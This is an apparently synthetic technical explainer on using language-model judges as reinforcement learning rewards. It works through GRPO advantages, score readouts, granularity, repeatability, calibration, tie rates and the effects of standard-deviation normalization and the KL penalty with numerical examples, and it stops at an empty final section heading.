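# Score granularity and calibration of language-model judges used as reinforcement learning rewards

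## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the *policy*, answers a prompt. A scoring procedure gives the answer a grade, called the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, so developers use a second model as the grader. It can be a *scalar reward model*, a network that outputs one real number for each answer, or a *generative judge*, a language model that reads the answer and writes a verdict such as "yes", "7" or "A".

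A judge's verdict is text, but the training algorithm needs a number. The obvious conversion is to read "7" as 7, but other conversions give different rewards for the same judgement. How much the difference matters depends on how the algorithm uses the rewards.

### The training loop

Much of the research on judges as reward sources uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. In each training step the algorithm takes a batch of prompts, and for each prompt the policy samples several answers (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*). These answers form a *group*. The reward source scores every answer, and the algorithm turns the scores into *advantages*:

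Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. The update raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, with a stronger update for a larger advantage in either direction. Clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually train an extra network, the value model, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need a value model.

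So a reward has no fixed worth. A 7 earns a positive advantage in a group that averages 5 and a negative one in a group that averages 8. If every answer gets the same reward, the group is *uniform*: all its advantages are zero and, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) notes, it produces no update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that they never divide by zero.)

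*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to the division by the standard deviation. Take eight answers to a mathematics problem, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every deviation from the mean. If seven are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33 and the division triples them. Prompts that the policy nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, thus gain weight simply because their rewards vary little. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division and keeps

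Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

It also drops a separate division by answer length. With division by the standard deviation, a judge's ratings on a 0–10 scale and the same ratings multiplied by ten give identical advantages. Without it, the multiplied ratings give advantages ten times as large, so whoever sets up the run has to choose the rating scale deliberately.

### Scalar reward models and their arbitrary zero

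The scalar reward model is the older grader, and it makes a useful comparison because its output is a real number from the start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that presented InstructGPT, gives the recipe. The developers took a language model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Human labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs with a winner and a loser. For each pair, training minimizes

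loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

where x is the prompt, r is the model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their scores. A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1.5 means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 82% of the time.

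The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give the same loss as scores of 102.0 and 100.5, and the amount added to both can vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, states as a lemma that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A companion lemma states that they also lead to the same optimal policy under the usual penalty for drift. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better, or that either is good. Because the loss doesn't set a zero point, InstructGPT's developers had to choose one, and they shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

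GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which cancels anything that all the answers to a prompt share, including the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. *DeepSeekMath* notes that comparing answers within a group suits reward models trained on comparisons. The gap between two scores is meaningful because, under Bradley-Terry, it is the log-odds that one answer beats the other. Dr. GRPO uses these gaps unchanged in the update, while standard GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation.

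### Rating, choosing and checking against a rubric

A reward model maps a prompt and an answer to a real number, while a generative judge maps its input to a probability distribution over verdicts (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026, *Opening LLM Judges*). The judge still has the final layer that a scalar reward model loses, so when the verdict is due it assigns a probability to "6", to "7" and to every other token in its vocabulary. The verdict a user sees is one token from that distribution.

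In *pointwise rating*, the judge scores a single answer on a scale, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A yes-or-no question is pointwise rating with a two-point scale.

In *pairwise choice* the judge reads two answers and names the better one. To turn this kind of judgement into a reward for a single answer, *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer with a reference answer that the model generates. It runs each comparison in both orders, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The reward is the average probability that the answer beats the reference. If that probability is 0.8 when the answer comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the reward is 0.7.

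*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes judges whose separate ratings of two answers contradict their direct comparison of the same two. Whether a judge rates answers separately or compares them directly can therefore change which answer gets reinforced, apart from any effect of score granularity.

The third format is the *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. In the version that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats as the common default, the judge assesses each criterion in a separate call and returns true or false. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total of the positive weights (negative weights are for faults). With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that satisfies the first and last criteria gets a reward of 0.7. The eight possible combinations of verdicts give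 only seven different rewards, because meeting the criterion worth 5 adds as much as meeting the other two together. The judge can also rate each criterion from 0 to 10, which gives many more possible totals. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also considers a looser arrangement, in which the judge sees the whole rubric at once and returns one overall score. Nobody can check the weighting in that case, because it happens inside the judge.

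### From verdict to number

A *readout* is the rule that turns the judge's output into a number. Suppose a judge rates an answer from 1 to 10, and its probabilities for the rating token are 0.1 on 6, 0.6 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. (The figures are invented.) Writing p(k) for the probability of rating k, this one judgement supports all of the following rewards:

| Readout | Formula | Reward |
|---|---|---|
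| Most likely verdict | the k with the largest p(k) | 7 |
| Sampled verdict | draw k with probability p(k) | 6, 7 or 8 |
| Average of K samples | (k₁ + … + k_K) / K | 7.25 if four draws give 7, 8, 7, 7 |
| Expected rating | Σ k · p(k) | 7.2 |
| 1st percentile | smallest k at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.01 | 6 |
| Risk-averse mean | expected rating − √(Σ p(k) · max(expected rating − k, 0)²) | 6.79 |
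| Probability of "yes" | p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) | 0.9 if "yes" means 7 or more; 0.3 if it means 8 or more |
| Trained probe | g(z), where z is the judge's internal activations | depends on the probe's training |

The most likely verdict and the sampled verdict, which developers get by default, use only the text and round the score. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of an answer whose true score is 3.8, which a judge restricted to whole numbers has to report as 4. Letting the judge write "3.8" does not fully solve the problem, because the number spans three tokens and the probability of the opening "3" mixes confidence in 3 with confidence in everything that might follow the decimal point. The expected rating avoids this by keeping each rating to a single token and averaging the ratings, weighted by their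 probabilities, which can produce a fraction. The implementer has to rescale the rating probabilities to add up to 1. Otherwise, if a tenth of the probability is on tokens that are not ratings, the weighted sum falls from 7.2 to 6.48 even though the balance among the ratings is unchanged.

Averaging repeated samples estimates the same 7.2 with more computation, but it works even when the judge's provider does not expose token probabilities. A single draw from the example distribution has a standard deviation of 0.6, and the mean of four independent draws has a standard deviation of 0.3. The 1st percentile and the risk-averse mean, which come from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), penalize an answer for the chance that it is poor. A developer who worries more about reinforcing bad answers than about missing good ones might want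 that penalty.

For yes-or-no questions, the probability of "yes" takes the place of the expected rating. In *SERPO*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply this to each criterion of a rubric. If the judge puts 0.72 on true and 0.08 on false, with the rest on other tokens, the criterion scores 0.72/0.80 = 0.9 rather than 1. They rescale the weighted total and use it as the reward in GRPO. Their stated reason for using probabilities is that hard verdicts create ties. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that probabilities, unlike true-or-false verdicts, can give equally weighted criteria unequal influence. Suppose the judge scores one criterion 0.95 when an answer meets it and 0.05 when it does not, and scores another 0.7 and 0.5. The judge separates good from bad on both, but with equal weights, meeting the first criterion adds 0.45 to the average and meeting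 the second adds only 0.10.

Many judges write out some reasoning before the verdict, and this changes what the token probabilities describe. They now give the chances of each verdict after that particular chain of reasoning, which is usually a narrower distribution than the judge would have had without it. A fresh call may reason differently and land elsewhere. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, therefore sample K chains, 32 by default, and average the probability of "yes" over them:

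r = (1/K) · Σ p(yes, given chain i)

Four chains that end at 0.99, 0.98, 0.03 and 0.97 average about 0.74, a number that no single chain comes near.

A probe produces a score without using the judge's verdict. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier on the judge's internal activations at the position where the rating would appear, and use its output as the score. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that its own probes require access to the judge's hidden states and a set of examples with known correct verdicts, and that they may need to be replaced whenever the judge is retrained.

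The choice of readout affects the update even when the judge's rating distribution for each answer stays the same. Suppose the example answer is in a group of four, and the other three have most likely ratings of 7, 7 and 8 and expected ratings of 6.9, 7.1 and 7.8. The group mean is 7.25 under both readouts. With the most likely rating as the reward, the example answer and the other two answers rated 7 each get a GRPO advantage of −0.58. With the expected rating, the example answer gets −0.15 and the answer at 6.9 gets −1.04.

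### Granularity, repeatability and calibration

People often run together three properties of a judge's scores when they call them "noisy" or "coarse".

*Granularity* is the number of distinct scores a judge gives in practice. The scale in the prompt sets only an upper limit. A judge with a 1–100 scale that gives only 70, 80, 85 and 90 has a granularity of four. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, the ties that matter are those within the group. In their study of rubric judges, Zhang and colleagues use the *tie rate*, the share of answer pairs in a group with exactly equal rewards. If six answers receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are ties, so the tie rate is 53.6% even though the rewards are not all equal.

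*Repeatability* is whether a second call on the same answer returns the same score. The same study measures it by judging each answer five times against each criterion and averaging the agreement over the ten pairs of calls. For the invented judge above, two sampled ratings match 46% of the time (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3²).

*Calibration* is how closely the judge's probabilities match observed frequencies. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 turn out to be correct, or preferred. A rating of 7 can't be tested this way until someone assigns it a probability. The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores already implies a probability that one answer is preferred to the other, which can be tested on labelled pairs even though the level of the scores is arbitrary. Usage of the term varies. Girrbach and colleagues, for instance, call ratings poorly calibrated when they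 cluster near the top of the scale, which is closer to a granularity problem.

A judge can have any one of these without the other two:

- Granularity alone: a judge returns a random number with four decimals at every call. Ties almost never happen, and the scores mean nothing.
- Repeatability alone: a judge returns 0.9 for every answer, every time, when half of the answers are wrong.
- Calibration alone: half of the answers are correct, and a judge has only two scores, 0.75 and 0.25. It gives a correct answer 0.75 on three calls out of four and 0.25 on the fourth, and does the reverse for a wrong answer. Of the answers that score 0.75 on any given call, exactly 75% are correct. Yet a second call returns the same score only 62.5% of the time.

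The last case shows why calibration figures can mislead. They describe a judge's scores in aggregate, while a policy update acts on the individual score each answer received.

Changing the readout can improve some of these properties without affecting others. If the judge answers without reasoning first, replacing a sampled rating with the expected rating gives finer scores and, apart from small numerical differences, the same score on every call. It does not improve calibration. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 for answers that are right 70% of the time will return the same overconfident score on every call.

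## What ties, noise and distorted scales do to the policy update: the mathematics

Suppose the policy has written eight answers to one prompt, and their true quality on a ten-point scale is 7.6, 7.4, 7.3, 7.2, 7.0, 6.9, 6.8 and 6.6. The mean is 7.1 and the standard deviation is 0.31. The table shows the GRPO advantages that four judges would produce if each reported the true quality as precisely as its scale allows.

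| True quality | Exact score | Nearest whole number | Pass at 7 or more | Pass at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | +1.60 | +2.65 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 7.4 | +0.96 | −0.38 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 7.3 | +0.64 | −0.38 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 7.2 | +0.32 | −0.38 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 7.0 | −0.32 | −0.38 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 6.9 | −0.64 | −0.38 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 6.8 | −0.96 | −0.38 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 6.6 | −1.60 | −0.38 | −1.29 | 0 |

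Rounding turns the top answer's score into an 8 and the other seven into 7s. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the tie rate is 21 pairs out of 28, or 75%. Because of the ties, the update also makes the answers at 7.4, 7.3 and 7.2 less likely, even though they are better than average, and penalizes them exactly as much as the worst answer.

Rounding also makes the advantages depend on where the scale's zero is, which subtracting the group mean was supposed to prevent. If all eight qualities drop by 0.2, the exact scores give the same advantages as before, but the rounded ratings become seven 7s and one 6. The worst answer now gets −2.65 and the rest get +0.38, so the update mainly discourages the worst answer instead of reinforcing the best one, even though the differences in quality haven't changed.

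A pass mark of 7 works fairly well here because it falls in the middle of the group's scores, while a pass mark of 5 provides no learning signal. As the policy improves, any fixed mark that once split its answers ends up below all of them.

### How often the whole group ties

For a yes-or-no judge, the chance of a uniform group is easy to derive. Let each of G answers pass with probability p, independently of the others. All of them pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

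P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers this is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9, 66% at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.99. Independence is a fair assumption if the policy samples each answer separately and the judge grades each in its own call, but it can fail if the judge reads the whole group in one call.

Applying the formula to a training set's overall pass rate underestimates the share of uniform groups, because p differs between prompts. Suppose half the prompts have p = 0.5 and every answer to the other half passes. The overall pass rate is 75%, for which the formula gives 10% uniform groups, but the actual share is 50%.

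*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. For groups of eight, the formula gives 44% uniform groups, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. Groups of 64 reduce the figure to 17%. It can't fall below 11.2%, the share of problems that the model solved either every time or never. A program marked these answers, so the percentages don't apply to any particular judge, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge's passes and fails.

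A finer scale doesn't help if the judge gives everything the same score, since whatever the whole group shares cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, state this as a lemma and then prove a version for a judge whose score multiplies another reward. In their setup the policy writes a plan, a second model with fixed parameters turns the plan into code, and tests check the code. The reward is half the test result plus half the product of the judge's score and the *uplift*, the amount by which the plan raises the second model's success rate. If the judge gives every plan in the group the score c, the expected reward is

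0.5 · (1 + c) · (success rate with the plan) − a constant for the prompt

and this ranks the plans exactly as the tests alone would. A constant judge score adds no ranking information. Han and colleagues ran into nearly this case when they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge: it gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 logged samples. The resulting system solved 51.54% of coding problems, against 52.28% with the tests as the only reward and 54.89% with a trained reward model in the judge's place.

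Two methods avoid wasting updates on uniform groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples new ones, which took 3.5 times as much sampling in a simulation by Bay and Yearick. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed threshold, so that every answer in an all-pass group gets +1 and every answer in an all-fail group gets −1. That makes some sense when all eight answers are wrong, since pushing the policy away from them raises the chance that a later group contains a right one. Neither method recovers the order of the tied answers. With a pass mark of 5, DAPO would skip the example prompt, and the threshold would reinforce the answer scored 6.6 as strongly as the one scored 7.6.

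### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Between a uniform group and a well-separated one lies the judge that ranks answers correctly but barely separates them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that such a grader can be a very slow teacher. The gradient of the expected reward is an average over answers of

(reward − mean reward) × (gradient of the answer's log-probability)

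If the first factor is small for every answer the policy is likely to write, the product is small too. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the typical (root-mean-square) size of the second factor. This alone doesn't rule out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration. Razin and colleagues close that gap by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward therefore grows at least as fast as

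(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over the initial policy's own answers, averaged across prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. It assumes exact gradients and vanishingly small steps.

An accurate reward model can still give scores with very little variance, because accuracy depends only on their order. Suppose the eight example scores are moved towards their mean by a factor of 100, so that they run from 7.105 down to 7.095. Every pair is still in the right order, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while an almost entirely inaccurate one that strongly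 rewards a single good answer can produce it quickly.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven reward sources scaled to a common range. One was a large reward model that served as the true reward. Another was a compressed copy of it, with perfect accuracy and the lowest variance of the seven. The other five were reward models of varying quality. Training on the compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. Across the compressed copy and the five ordinary reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These correlations rest on only six points, one of which, the compressed copy, was made to demonstrate the argument.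 The advantage of high variance was also partly limited to early training. When training on an imperfect reward model went on long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Zero reward variance means the policy learns nothing from a coarse judge, as with the pass mark of 5, but positive variance doesn't show that the judge separates good answers from bad ones. In the eight-answer group, rounding to whole numbers ties three quarters of the pairs, yet slightly raises the variance from 0.098 to 0.109. A judge that scored at random would also produce plenty of variance.

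The theorem also concerns updates that don't divide by the standard deviation. Most of the Pythia runs used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers without rescaling the result. Standard GRPO would stretch the compressed scores back to +1.60 and −1.60. Compression then wouldn't slow training, but GRPO would stretch any error in the scores by the same factor.

### Sampled, probability and greedy readouts

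Whether a token probability is a less noisy version of the verdict, as is often said, depends on how the judge would otherwise have produced its verdict.

Let q be the probability that the judge puts on "yes" for some answer. If the judge samples its verdict, the reward is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is q and its variance is q(1 − q). Using q as the reward keeps the expectation and removes this variance. This is an instance of *Rao-Blackwellization*, replacing a random quantity with its conditional expectation. *Rao-Blackwellized Stochastic Gradients for Discrete Distributions* (2018) gives the general argument for gradients that involve discrete choices. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the policy. It rewards the policy's reasoning with the probability that the correct answer follows it,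 instead of sampling a final answer and checking it. The paper proves that, when only one answer string is correct, the resulting gradient has the same expectation as the sampled version and no more variance.

There is a catch for GRPO. Equal expected rewards mean equal expected advantages only if the advantages are linear in the rewards. That holds for Dr. GRPO, which just subtracts the mean, but not after division by the standard deviation. Take a group of two answers with q = 0.9 and q = 0.8:

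- Without the division, the token probabilities give the better answer an advantage of +0.05, and sampled verdicts give it +0.05 on average.
- With the division, the token probabilities give it +1, because two unequal rewards always become +1 and −1. Sampled verdicts differ only 26% of the time, favouring the better answer in 18% of cases and the worse one in 8%, so its average advantage is +0.10.

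Under standard GRPO, then, switching from sampled verdicts to probabilities does more than reduce noise. It changes the average update as well.

A *greedy* judge always emits its most likely verdict. Its reward is 1 when q is above one half and 0 when q is below, so there is no sampling noise to remove. Replacing the verdict with q changes the training objective. Suppose one policy always writes answers with q = 0.6, and a second writes answers with q = 0.95 four times out of five and q = 0.4 the rest of the time. The greedy verdict gives the first policy an average reward of 1.0 and the second 0.8. Using q as the reward gives them 0.6 and 0.84, which reverses their ranking.

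If the judge's probabilities are right, the second policy is correct 84% of the time and the first 60%, yet the greedy reward is higher for the first. If the probabilities above one half carry no real information, the greedy reward loses nothing by ignoring them. So the case for using probabilities instead of greedy verdicts depends on how good the probabilities are. Without division, the variance argument for using probabilities instead of sampled verdicts holds however bad the probabilities are.

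The same contrast appears on a rating scale. If the judge of the eight answers splits its probability between neighbouring whole numbers so that the expected rating equals the true quality, the answer at 7.4 gets 60% on 7 and 40% on 8. The expected rating then reproduces the table's exact column, and the greedy rating reproduces its whole-number column. Sampled ratings are correct on average, but their noise has a mean variance of 0.17, compared with a variance of 0.10 for true quality within the group.

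### Noise from the reasoning

If the judge reasons before its verdict, q varies with the reasoning. Call the reasoning trace T and the probability of "yes" after it q(T). The law of total variance splits the variance of a sampled verdict V into two parts:

Var(V) = E[q(T)(1 − q(T))] + Var[q(T)]

The first term is the noise from drawing the final token once the reasoning is finished, and the second is the variation between reasoning traces. *MMR1* (2025) uses this decomposition for a policy's reasoning and final answer, and the same algebra applies to a judge.

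Suppose the four traces from the earlier example, which end at 0.99, 0.98, 0.03 and 0.97, are equally likely. Their average is 0.7425, so a sampled verdict has variance 0.7425 × 0.2575 = 0.191. The final-token term contributes 0.022 and the between-trace term 0.169. Reading the probability after a single trace removes the final-token term, about 11% of the total. Most of the variance remains because each trace nearly determines the verdict before the final token, and different traces lead to different verdicts.

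Averaging over K independent traces shrinks the between-trace term as well:

| Readout | Variance | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sampled verdicts | Var(V) / K | 0.191 | 0.048 | 0.0060 |
| Average of token probabilities | Var[q(T)] / K | 0.169 | 0.042 | 0.0053 |

For a judge like this, the number of traces matters far more than access to token probabilities. But a judge that answers without reasoning has no traces to vary, so reading q once removes all the sampling noise.

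Greedy decoding makes the judge's trace repeatable but not necessarily representative. If the trace it produces is the one ending at 0.03, every call returns "no". Repeated calls then agree perfectly, but they don't reveal the average of 0.74.

### Averages and majority votes

The mean and the majority vote of k samples from the judge both become more repeatable as k grows. The mean approaches the expected rating, while the vote approaches the most likely one.

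For the answer at 7.4, the mean of nine samples can take ten values from 7 to 8, with a standard deviation of 0.16 around 7.4. The vote can only be 7 or 8. It is 8 in 27% of cases with nine samples, compared with 40% for a single sample and about 2% with 101 samples. Adding samples makes the vote less noisy, but it also brings back the rounding error, because the vote is then almost always 7.

Majority votes also produce more uniform groups. If each of eight answers has q = 0.9, a single sampled verdict leaves 43% of groups uniform. A majority of nine verdicts passes each answer with probability 0.999, which leaves 99% of groups uniform. Because the eight answers have equal q, every difference the single verdict finds between them is random and would train the policy on noise, so its lower share of uniform groups is not a reason to prefer it. The mean of nine verdicts also separates answers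 with equal q, though the problem is milder. When q does differ between the answers, the mean can reflect the difference, which a majority vote mostly hides.

How much averaging is worth buying depends on how close the answers are. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often noise flips the sign of an advantage, assuming independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. Subtracting the group mean leaves noise with standard deviation σ√(1 − 1/G), so an answer whose true distance from the group mean is d gets the right sign with probability

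Φ(d / (σ√(1 − 1/G)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the eight-answer group, with σ = 0.4 (close to the noise of the sampled ratings), the results are:

| True distance from the mean | Wrong sign, one call | Wrong sign, mean of four calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | under 1% |

Four calls nearly settle the direction for the best and worst answers but do little for those in the middle.

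Less noise should help, other things being equal, but in one experiment more averaging did not consistently improve results. Han and colleagues estimate a plan's uplift by comparing the average of K binary test results with the plan to the average of K without it. They prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its variance falls as 1/K. Trained with K = 1, 3 and 5, their system solved 53.75%, 54.89% and 53.18% of coding problems. They suggest that heavier averaging makes small positive and negative effects cancel. That explanation is hard to reconcile with an unbiased estimate, and differences of one or two points in a single sweep may well be due to chance.

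### What dividing by the standard deviation hides

In standard GRPO, any positive linear rescaling of a group's rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so a judge that uses the whole scale has the same effect as one that compresses the same pattern of scores into a small part of it. If a judge gives only two scores, the advantages depend only on which responses get the higher one, so rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as 0.8 and 0.3, or 0.51 and 0.50.

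This invariance helps when a judge has an odd scale, but it does harm when the size of a reward gap is informative. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups with rewards 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.45, 0.5, 0.55. After division by the standard deviation, both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If the judge's error is about 0.05, the second group is mostly noise, yet it moves the policy as far as the first. The paper reports faster improvement and higher peak reward without the division.

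*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives a more general condition by treating each reward as true utility plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation is harmless when the noise is small, but it amplifies the noise when the true utilities are close together. In the paper's experiments, dropping the division improved win rates and the diversity of answers with a Bradley-Terry style reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) adds that, under this normalization, the lower bound on a prompt's gradient error is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. If the eight answers' scores were half as far apart and the judge no more precise, the bound would be four times as high.

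Yes-or-no verdicts have their own version of this problem. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write the advantages for a group with pass rate p as

pass: √((1 − p)/p)  fail: −√(p/(1 − p))

One pass in eight gives advantages of +2.65 for the pass and −0.38 for each fail, which is why the whole-number column of the first table has those values. If all eight answers deserve to pass and the judge wrongly fails one, that answer gets −2.65. Bay and Yearick show that the update equals the standard deviation of the verdicts times the difference between the average gradients for passing and failing answers. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a seven-to-one split, against a maximum of 0.5 for an even one. Setting aside the difference between the average gradients, one false verdict therefore produces two thirds of the strongest possible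 update in a group that should have produced none. Under Dr. GRPO the multiplier is the variance, which is 0.11 against a maximum of 0.25, so the false verdict produces a smaller share of the maximum.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show that, in large groups, the division makes GRPO maximize 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the pass rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so an extra percentage point of pass rate counts more than twice as much at 5% or 95% as at 50%. That can help with hard prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of prompts ended at a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it, though each simulated prompt had a single adjustable parameter and a noiseless checker. But the division also gives the most weight to pass rates near 0 or 1, where a judge's occasional false verdicts make up the largest share of the apparent differences.

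Division does its clearest damage when the reward is meant to teach honest probabilities, as when developers train a forecaster or a judge to state its confidence. A *proper scoring rule* is a reward whose expected value is highest for the true probability. One example is the Brier score, here minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a group contains two forecasts, 0.70 and 0.99. The forecast of 0.99 scores slightly higher than 0.70 if the event happens and much lower if it doesn't, so on average the Brier score favours 0.70 by 0.084. After division, the forecast of 0.99 gets an advantage of +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the policy learns to overstate its confidence.

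*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this bias towards overconfidence for GRPO in general and finds that the updates are approximately unbiased without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) confirms the bias by training a forecasting agent based on GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division. Division made the stated probabilities progressively worse but did not significantly change the accuracy of the top prediction.

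### When absolute values matter

Calibrating a judge changes its scores, usually without changing their order. Whether that affects the policy depends on the rest of the training setup.

Under standard GRPO with the judge as the only reward, linear corrections do nothing but curved ones do. Take an overconfident judge that gives three answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.80 and 0.50. A common correction halves the log-odds, which turns these into 0.875, 0.667 and 0.50. The ranking is the same, but the middle answer's advantage changes from +0.20 to −0.09, because it was above the old average and is below the new one. (Rank-based advantages, which use only the order, would be immune.)

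Without the division, the size of the gaps between scores also affects the update. If the judge's probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.95 on coding prompts and from 0.55 to 0.60 on medical ones, the largest gap between two coding answers carries 18 times the weight of the largest gap between two medical ones. That is appropriate if the medical answers really are nearly equal in quality, but if they differ more than the judge's scores show, the policy will learn too little from the medical prompts.

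When a judge's score is added to other rewards, its scale determines how much it counts relative to them. Suppose the eight answers also earn one point for citing a source, and the answer rated 7.0 has a citation while the one rated 7.6 does not. The totals are 8.0 and 7.6, so the citation decides which answer scores higher. If the developer stores the same ratings on a 0–100 scale, the totals are 71 and 76, and the citation hardly counts. Dividing the total by its standard deviation afterwards doesn't undo this. Han and colleagues give the general condition for a judge score added to uplift with equal weight: the plan with less uplift wins whenever its lead in judge score exceeds its deficit in uplift. An inflated judge score can therefore outweigh a measured result. Adding the same constant to every judge score still has no effect.

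The penalty for drifting away from the reference model brings in the scale once more. In the usual formulation, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer:

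r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The ratio between two answers' probabilities therefore changes by a factor of exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β = 0.5 and exact scores, the answer scored 7.6 gains on the one scored 7.4 by a factor of 1.5, and on the one scored 6.6 by a factor of 7.4. With whole-number ratings the three answers get 8, 7 and 7, so the first gains on both others by a factor of 7.4, and the ratio between those two doesn't change. Multiplying all the ratings by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Sampling noise doesn't appear in the formula, because the objective contains only expected rewards. Training on sampled verdicts therefore has the same optimum as training on the expected score computed from token probabilities, but training on greedy verdicts has a different one.

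The exponent magnifies overconfidence. With β = 0.1, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.50 shift the ratio by a factor of 110. If the first answer's real chance of being correct is 0.70, the factor should have been 7.4. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, if treated as fixed, works like multiplying β by that standard deviation. The scale is therefore still not neutral, and the policy may drift furthest on the prompts whose answers' scores differ least. Some developers, such as Zhou and colleagues, drop the penalty. The optimum then puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers, and the scale affects only how training gets there.

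Even where absolute values matter, a judge can be calibrated on average and still provide no learning signal. If half of the policy's answers are correct and the judge gives every answer 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero. Calibration on the policy's current answers ensures that the average reward equals the average accuracy. The gradient depends on how that average changes when the policy shifts towards some answers and away from others, so the judge's probabilities have to be right for the particular answers the policy is choosing between.

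## Audits of ties and repeatability on fixed answers

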